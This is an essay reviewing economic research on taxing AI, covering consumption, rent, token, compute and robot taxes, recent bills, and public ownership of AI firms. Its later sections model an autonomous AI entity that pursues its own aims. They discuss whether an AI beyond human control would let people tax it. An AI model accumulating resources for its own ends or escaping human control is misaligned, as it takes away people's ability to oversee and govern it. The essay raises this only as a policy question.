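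This weakens the case for sparing capital in a country that cannot raise its consumption tax far enough. It does not overturn Korinek and Lockwood's result, because Straub and Werning rule out consumption taxes. They do so because such taxes can capture existing wealth, which is why Korinek and Lockwood want to use them. The advice to spare capital also suits AI companies, and Korinek held an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when he and Lockwood published it. Korinek and Lockwood state that Anthropic had no input.

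### An economy without wages

Korinek and Lockwood then consider the extreme case in which labour earns nothing and people differ only in how much capital they own. If the government hands out the revenue equally, each person's consumption is

c = [1/(1 + τ)] × (what their own capital would pay for) + [τ/(1 + τ)] × (average consumption)

As the tax rises, the second part comes to dominate. Suppose one person's capital would pay for 9 units of consumption a year and another's for 1, an average of 5.

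| Consumption tax | Richer person consumes | Poorer person consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1 |
| 25% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 7 | 3 |
| 900% | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Total consumption stays at 10, because there is no work to discourage and a constant tax does not affect the return on saving. Korinek and Lockwood count everyone's welfare equally, so in their model the government should set the tax rate as high as it can, which brings everyone's consumption closer to the average.

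The model leaves out the work of inventing things and managing companies, which a 900 per cent tax on everything people buy would discourage. Its result is more persuasive for an economy where machines do that work too.

Korinek and Lockwood use the extreme case to show which direction policy should take. Raising all of today's American tax revenue from consumption would require a tax rate of about 37.5 per cent. If the tax also had to fund the extreme case's transfer of 9 per cent of GDP, the rate would be about 51 per cent, assuming consumption remained two-thirds of the economy.

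At such rates, people would try harder to avoid the tax. Some would buy on the black market, and the government would have to spend more on enforcement. Others would do more for themselves. A tax on all goods makes dishwashers more expensive but does not tax the time people spend washing dishes by hand, so some people will do that even when a machine would be the better choice. People without jobs would have more time for this. The damage from the tax also grows roughly with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the damage.

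Governments could limit the damage by taxing some goods more than others. Economists mostly advise against this today because of a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Stiglitz. They showed that, under fairly broad conditions, a progressive tax on earnings redistributes more efficiently than extra taxes on luxuries such as yachts. But a tax on earnings is little help when inequality comes from wealth. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would put higher taxes on goods that go with untaxed activities, which might include washing-up liquid in the dishwashing example. They also suggest taxing digital services, which are easy to monitor, more than goods that people can easily sell on the black market.

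If the consumption tax still can't go high enough, Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on the normal return to capital. The tax moves money from people with a lot of capital to people with little. Like the robot tax, it wastes almost nothing at a low rate, but the waste grows as the rate rises. The best rate is therefore higher when ownership is more concentrated, and lower when savers respond more strongly to the tax.

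### Finding the rents

A government could tax rents much more heavily than the normal return, if it could identify them. Korinek and Lockwood's examples include land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, datasets that nobody can replicate, and profits from market power. They argue that separating rents from other capital income is more worthwhile when capital receives a larger share of total income. For example, if rents made up a fifth of capital income in the extreme scenario, an 80 per cent tax on them would raise 8.8 per cent of GDP, nearly enough to pay for the transfer to cognitive workers.

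A consumption tax taxes rents when their owners spend them, so a separate tax on rents matters most when the consumption tax is limited. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would raise the tax on fixed factors until people who own more of them no longer tend to need money less than others do. If the government cannot tell fixed factors from ordinary capital and must tax both at one rate, that rate should be higher than it would be for ordinary capital alone.

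In theory, a cash-flow tax falls only on rents, without the government having to identify them. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but they cannot deduct interest. If the tax rate is 50 per cent and a company invests $100, its tax bill falls by $50, so the state in effect pays for half the project. If the project returns $105, the state and the company each get $52.50, a return of 5 per cent on what they put in. If 5 per cent is the normal return, the tax leaves the company no worse off. If the project returns $150, each gets $75, and the state has taken half of the rent without making the project less attractive.

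To keep this symmetry, the state must also bear half the losses from failed projects, which is hard to arrange. Governments can also easily mistake the reward for taking a risk as a rent. Suppose ten AI companies each invest $1 billion. Nine lose everything and one gets back $11 billion. The winner's profit looks like an enormous rent, but the ten together earned only 10 per cent. A tax that took most of the winner's profit and ignored the losers would have left the ten with a combined loss.

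Fixed factors can be just as hard to identify. Known rare earth deposits are fixed today, but mining companies may find more if they expect to profit. The same is true of a valuable dataset that a company spent money to collect. For market power, the government can also enforce competition law, which passes the rent to consumers as lower prices.

### Should the money depend on work?

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl (2025) finds the move to consumption taxes less radical than it sounds. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and the United States lets people deduct many kinds of saving from their taxable income, so for most households its income tax resembles a progressive consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood agree with much of this in the final version of the primer. Weinzierl thinks helping displaced workers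 is the bigger problem. He suspects a universal basic income would do little to help society adjust, and instead suggests large subsidies for work, including work that pays little today but gives people a sense of meaning.

Korinek and Lockwood answer with a result from Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*. Korinek and Juelfs argue that as machines produce more, society should phase out work, starting with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. People who like their work could carry on while receiving a basic income, even if it paid nothing. The government should subsidise work only when it benefits other people, for example by strengthening social ties or political stability, or when workers underestimate what it does for them. The best subsidy is

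s = (benefit to others + benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects) / u′

where u′ is the value of an extra dollar to the worker. Dividing by u′ converts the benefits into money. Suppose an hour of work is worth $2 to other people and gives the worker $5 worth of company and structure, of which the worker expects only $4. The subsidy should be $3 an hour. If the worker correctly expected the full $5, it should be $2.

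Meaning alone is therefore no reason for a subsidy, because people who know that a job is meaningful will take it for less pay. Weinzierl's proposal is justified only if people misjudge the value of work or if others benefit from it. Some evidence supports both claims. Korinek and Juelfs cite a survey of research linking job loss to worse health, social withdrawal, family disruption and poorer school results for workers' children. They also note that retirement on average makes people happier, which suggests that much of the harm comes from how society treats people without jobs. The comparison is imperfect, since people usually plan for retirement and feel they have earned it. Korinek and Juelfs accept that a society may need a generation to get used to life without work, and that governments may want to support jobs in the meantime.

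They also argue that unconditional payments push wages up, because some people work less and labour becomes scarcer. A work subsidy would tend to push wages down, so employers would keep part of the money. But an unconditional income is expensive while wages still matter. In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs calculated that $1,000 a month for every American would use up almost all federal revenue, and they proposed starting with a much smaller sum.

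Diamond and Saez give another reason to subsidise low-paid work: it can save the government money. Suppose the state pays $10,000 to people without jobs and $6,000 to low-paid workers. If it raises the workers' payment to $7,000, each person who takes a job as a result costs the state $3,000 less. This favours Weinzierl's approach early in Stage 1, as long as there are jobs that pay enough for workers to need less support. When wages are close to zero, workers need almost as much support as people without jobs, so the saving disappears.

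## Where do taxes on compute, tokens, robots and AI-owned capital fit?

Most proposals to tax AI target a visible object, such as a robot, a chip or a token. Korinek and Lockwood sort five of these proposals by who uses the taxed object. If people use it for themselves, the tax is a consumption tax and suits Stage 1, when people still do the consuming. If companies use it to make something else, the tax falls on productive capital. They would mostly reserve such taxes for Stage 2, when AI systems do much of the consuming.

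| Tax | What it falls on | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Text, images or video that a model generates for final users | 1 |
| Digital services tax | AI subscriptions and similar services for consumers | 1 |
| Robot services tax | Robotic cleaning, care or entertainment for consumers | 1 |
| Compute tax | Owning or using computing hardware | 2 |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating robots | 2 |

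### One service, two customers

Suppose a household and an accounting firm each buy $100 worth of the same AI service, and the government taxes AI at 10 per cent. The household pays $110 and has a little less to spend on other things, as with any consumption tax. But if the firm can do the same job with older software for $105, it drops the AI. The government then collects nothing from the firm, and the job costs the economy $105 instead of $100.

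If the firm keeps the AI, its clients pay tax on it twice. Say the firm adds $200 of staff time to the $100 of AI and charges $300, in a country that also taxes all consumer purchases at 10 per cent. Without a token tax, the client pays $30 in tax, $10 of it on the AI. With a $10 token tax, the firm charges $310 and the client pays another $31 in consumer tax, so the government gets $41 in all. The AI part of the job is now taxed at 21 per cent, while the staff's part is still taxed at 10 per cent.

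Exempting business use therefore doesn't leave AI untaxed, because the tax on the final product already covers it. A value-added tax exempts business use automatically by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases. In a country whose value-added tax covers AI services, adding a token tax on consumers only raises the tax rate on AI.

The line between the two kinds of customer is not always clear. A translator may use one subscription for work and for planning holidays. In their plain-language article, Korinek and Lockwood give "AI customer support" as an example of a service to end users, although companies usually buy it. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports a more basic objection, that nobody can say for certain what counts as one robot or one token. Taxing a percentage of the price avoids counting tokens. It also avoids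 a problem with fixed fees, which become a larger share of the price as prices fall. A fee of $1 per million tokens is a 10 per cent tax when a million tokens cost $10 and a 100 per cent tax when they cost $1. An annual charge per robot would still require someone to decide whether a warehouse with 50 moving arms contains one robot or 50.

Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax in Stage 1 to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) also opposes a compute tax because, it argues, the tax would slow productivity growth and push investment abroad.

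Taxing chipmakers differs from taxing the data centres that buy their chips. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to develop and make, including a normal return for the maker's investors, and sells for $30,000. A tax on the data centre makes computing more expensive, but a 50 per cent tax on the maker's extra $20,000 raises $10,000 per chip and gives the maker no reason to sell fewer. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing such economic rents at any stage, though part of the $20,000 may be the reward for research that could have failed.

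### Raising money or changing behaviour

Korinek and Lockwood judge taxes as sources of revenue, and in their first footnote they set aside steering technology, social harms from AI and existential risk. Korinek and Stiglitz's case for taxing robots has a different purpose, protecting wages, so it only seems to contradict this advice. Later in the primer, Korinek and Lockwood accept that a robot tax can push companies towards technologies that help workers, and that taxes on compute and tokens can do much the same.

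Together, the two lines of research suggest that a robot tax might be useful early on, while wages are still worth protecting. It loses that purpose once labour is worth little, then comes back in Stage 2 as a way to raise money.

A single tax can't do well at both slowing automation and raising revenue. In the robot economy described earlier, the tax that fully restored the old wage raised nothing, because firms stopped buying robots. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel say of current proposals that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and that one that raises serious money probably does little to slow AI down. They add that the base of a compute tax on training would shrink as training became more efficient. They would rather strengthen taxes on capital income in general, contrary to Korinek and Lockwood's advice to leave the normal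 return untaxed.

If a compute tax is meant to improve safety, the government may want it to reduce computing. Standard theory, which Korinek and Lockwood accept, recommends taxing activities that harm others, ideally by the amount of the expected harm. The tax on a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of damage should then be $10 million. If the chance is one in ten thousand, it should be $1 billion. But nobody knows these probabilities to within a factor of 100, and a tax on all chips would fall as heavily on weather forecasting as on a dangerous model. These are good reasons for caution about a compute tax for safety, and perhaps for preferring a licence or a limit, but they differ from the reasons in the primer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, address this neglected side by considering taxes as a response to environmental damage,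 displaced workers and artists, and the systemic risks of rapid development.

### What legislators and companies have made of it

The bill closest to a token tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three Democrats introduced in the US House of Representatives in August 2026. As Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), large AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent, and the money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

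A tax on an AI company's revenue applies to sales to firms as well as households unless the law exempts sales to firms, as Korinek and Lockwood would want. But the waste from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 2 per cent tax on business use does about one twenty-fifth of the damage of the 10 per cent tax in the accounting example. The link to unemployment seems a bigger problem. It makes AI more expensive whenever jobs are scarce, which may be what the sponsors want, but that includes ordinary recessions that have nothing to do with AI.

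Other proposals would tax data centres. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill to charge them 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which its sponsor expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. It also describes a plan by Senator Ron Wyden to tax data-centre operators' receipts. Both are close to compute taxes in Korinek and Lockwood's terms.

Wyden would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of data-centre equipment immediately. This proposal is harder to classify. A cash-flow tax allows this deduction but not a deduction for interest, and Korinek and Lockwood note that a company that gets both can end up with a subsidy for debt-financed investment. Ending a subsidy is easier to defend than imposing a penalty, but a change that applied only to data centres would tilt investment towards other equipment. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation objects to singling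 out data centres and fears they would move overseas.

Some analysts accept Korinek and Lockwood's account of the problem but group the solutions differently. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites them for the share of federal revenue that comes from labour. He groups taxes by who pays, and lists discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power among their aims. His token tax is in the group that falls on AI companies and "enterprise users", but Korinek and Lockwood would exempt those users. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) groups the options by whether they aim to distribute income more fairly, address specific harms, or give the public a stake in AI companies.

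Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) is the clearest use of the two stages in a policy document. Anthropic explains that token taxes on end users suit an economy where people are still the main consumers, while taxes on compute might work better once AI systems consume much of the economy's resources. It writes that such taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would reduce its profits, and places them among ideas for moderate disruption, with measurable wage declines and job losses.

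In its Economic Policy Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) puts these taxes further in the future. It mentions levies on AI use, "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue", only for a scenario in which unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and says it is not ready to advocate any specific policy for that case. It also does not distinguish between consumers and productive capital. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to strengthen consumption taxes now. As an AI company, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the later date, although it writes that it is willing to pay its fair share. Anthropic cites Korinek and Stiglitz in arguing that governments may need to steer or slow the spread of AI. It supports rules to manage the pace of displacement at a lower threshold than the levies, when unemployment reaches about 10 per cent, as long as the rules bind every company.

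### Living off an AI's capital

In Stage 2 a consumption tax raises too little, because people no longer do most of the spending. Korinek and Lockwood model this with a single AI entity that owns all the capital. The entity could represent a company whose few owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest, or autonomous AI systems that accumulate resources for their own ends. Everyone else lives on what the government collects from the entity.

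Let K be the entity's capital and A the output from each unit, counting the capital that survives the year. The entity spends part of this output on its own aims. The government can't tax that spending, and people get nothing from it. The entity values next year at γ times this year, where γ is below 1, and under the preferences that Korinek and Lockwood assume, it always spends a share 1 − γ of its output. That leaves γAK. The government takes a share τ, and the entity reinvests the rest:

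people's consumption = τγAK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)γAK

A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood call this a harvesting problem, since the government is in the position of someone deciding how much to cut from a growing tree. If the entity starts with capital K₀, consumption after t years is

cₜ = τγAK₀ × [(1 − τ)γA]ᵗ

Suppose people's welfare each year is the logarithm of their consumption, and each year counts β times as much as the one before. Adding up all the years and leaving out the terms that don't contain τ gives

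ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

This is largest when (1 − β)(1 − τ) = βτ, so the best rate is

τ = 1 − β

With a human discount factor (β) of 0.96, the government should take 4 per cent a year. This rate depends only on human impatience, not on the AI's productivity or patience.

That neat answer depends on the logarithm. More generally, let σ measure how willing people are to shift consumption between years, with the logarithm corresponding to σ = 1. The best rate is then

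τ = 1 − β^σ × (γA)^(σ − 1)

Korinek and Lockwood's alternative values of β = 0.96, σ = 0.5 and γA = 1.2 give about 11 per cent. People with a low σ harvest more now because they would rather not wait for wealth that their descendants will have in abundance anyway.

Both rates apply to the surviving capital as well as the year's gain, so they are heavier than they sound. If γA is 1.2, an entity that starts with 100 units of capital has 120 left after its own spending, a net return of 20. The last column below uses the unrounded rate of 10.6 per cent.

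| | Tax of 4% | Tax of about 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in the first year | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| Tax as a share of the net return | 24% | 63% |
| Yearly growth of capital | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Tax 30 years later | 335 | 106 |

The lower rate looks similar to that of the American corporate income tax, which takes 21 per cent of profits. If the AI economy grows more slowly and γA is only 1.05, the best rate under the logarithm is still 4 per cent, but it takes 4.2 of a net return of 5, or 84 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood think governments could build this tax on the corporate income tax, but would have to remove the deductions that currently exempt much of the normal return.

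### Would the machines pay?

In the model, the AI entity doesn't change its spending when the tax rises. A lower return makes saving less worthwhile, but it also leaves the entity poorer later, which gives it more reason to save. With logarithmic preferences, these two effects cancel. Those preferences simplify the algebra, but there is no particular reason to expect an AI system to have them, and with others the tax would change its spending. For example, if σ were 2, γ 0.9 and A 1.2, a 10 per cent tax would cut the share of output that the entity leaves for reinvestment and taxes from 97 to 87 per cent, because it would spend more on its own aims now instead of saving at a lower return.

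The entity also can't hide its capital or move it abroad. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) point out that when capital is mobile, any capital tax raises less revenue and reduces growth more unless governments coordinate. As an illustration, if each percentage point of tax in the model also drove about 1 per cent of the remaining capital out of the country permanently, the best rate would fall from 4 per cent to about 2 per cent. Data centres are hard to move once built, but companies can build new ones anywhere with enough power.

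Weinzierl doubts that the tax would mean anything if the AI were beyond human control, and asks why such a system would let people tax it. Korinek and Lockwood assume in their model that the government can collect the tax, so the model doesn't resolve this doubt. The objection applies fully to autonomous systems that pursue their own ends. It applies less to a company with a few very rich human owners, whom a government might still be able to tax, though they would have plenty of money to fight it. Korinek and Lockwood also mention an AI that a government or charity runs for human benefit. Such a system would need no tax, because it could spend nothing on aims of its own and pay out a share 1 − β of its resources each year.

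Where people remain in charge, Weinzierl is less worried about taxing capital than Korinek and Lockwood are. He expects so much abundance that discouraging some investment would be a minor concern. He also argues that taxes help people see their economic system as legitimate, and that this may be worth far more than the lost investment. He thinks most countries agree, because they tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the theory against taxing capital. They may have other motives, such as the ease of collecting money from companies, and he does not try to measure the benefit of legitimacy. But if he is right, his argument also counts against sparing capital in Stage 1.

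### Owning a share instead

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could also prepare by spreading ownership of AI. A sovereign wealth fund, which is a public investment fund, could hold shares in AI companies. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share exceptional profits widely. Universal basic capital would give every citizen a stake of their own.

All three work as insurance. If AI transforms the economy, the shares pay well just as tax revenue from wages shrinks, and if it doesn't, the state still has its old tax base. Korinek and Lockwood say that in the second case returns would "remain modest", which is a little optimistic, because a fund that bought AI shares at the height of a boom could lose much of its money. Share prices already include the gains that investors expect, so a fund that pays the market price can't count on a bargain, but it does get money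 when the state needs it.

A fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would also need assets worth 225 per cent of GDP to cover the transfer of 9 per cent of GDP in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. In its framework, Anthropic proposes capital accounts for all Americans, starting before any disruption is visible, but concedes that they grow too slowly to make up for job losses in the near future. An account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7 per cent a year holds about $3,400 after 18 years.

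A government could also take shares instead of buying them. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give the public a stake in them. Ramzanali notes that all three pay no corporate income tax because they have yet to make a profit. A tax like this can still reach them. But it is the kind of levy on existing wealth that Korinek and Lockwood avoid, and investors who had just lost half of a company would fear another such tax.

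Once the state owns shares, ownership has some advantages over taxation. Dynan and colleagues observe that a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but that selling off a public stake would be harder. They add that people may see dividends as income they have earned. Companies also avoid taxes to leave more for their shareholders, so a public shareholder gains from tax avoidance even though the tax authority loses money. But a government that relies on AI profits may become reluctant to regulate the companies that make them.

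Windfall clauses avoid these disputes because they are voluntary, but they bind only the companies that sign, and the company that ends up with the windfall may be one founded after the others signed. Citizens who receive shares of their own may sell them when they need money, which could concentrate ownership again.

Korinek and Lockwood hope that widespread ownership would delay Stage 2, since people who receive AI's profits will spend some of them. If Stage 2 came anyway, shareholders would face a version of Weinzierl's question, because a share in an AI company has value only while somebody can make the company pay a dividend.
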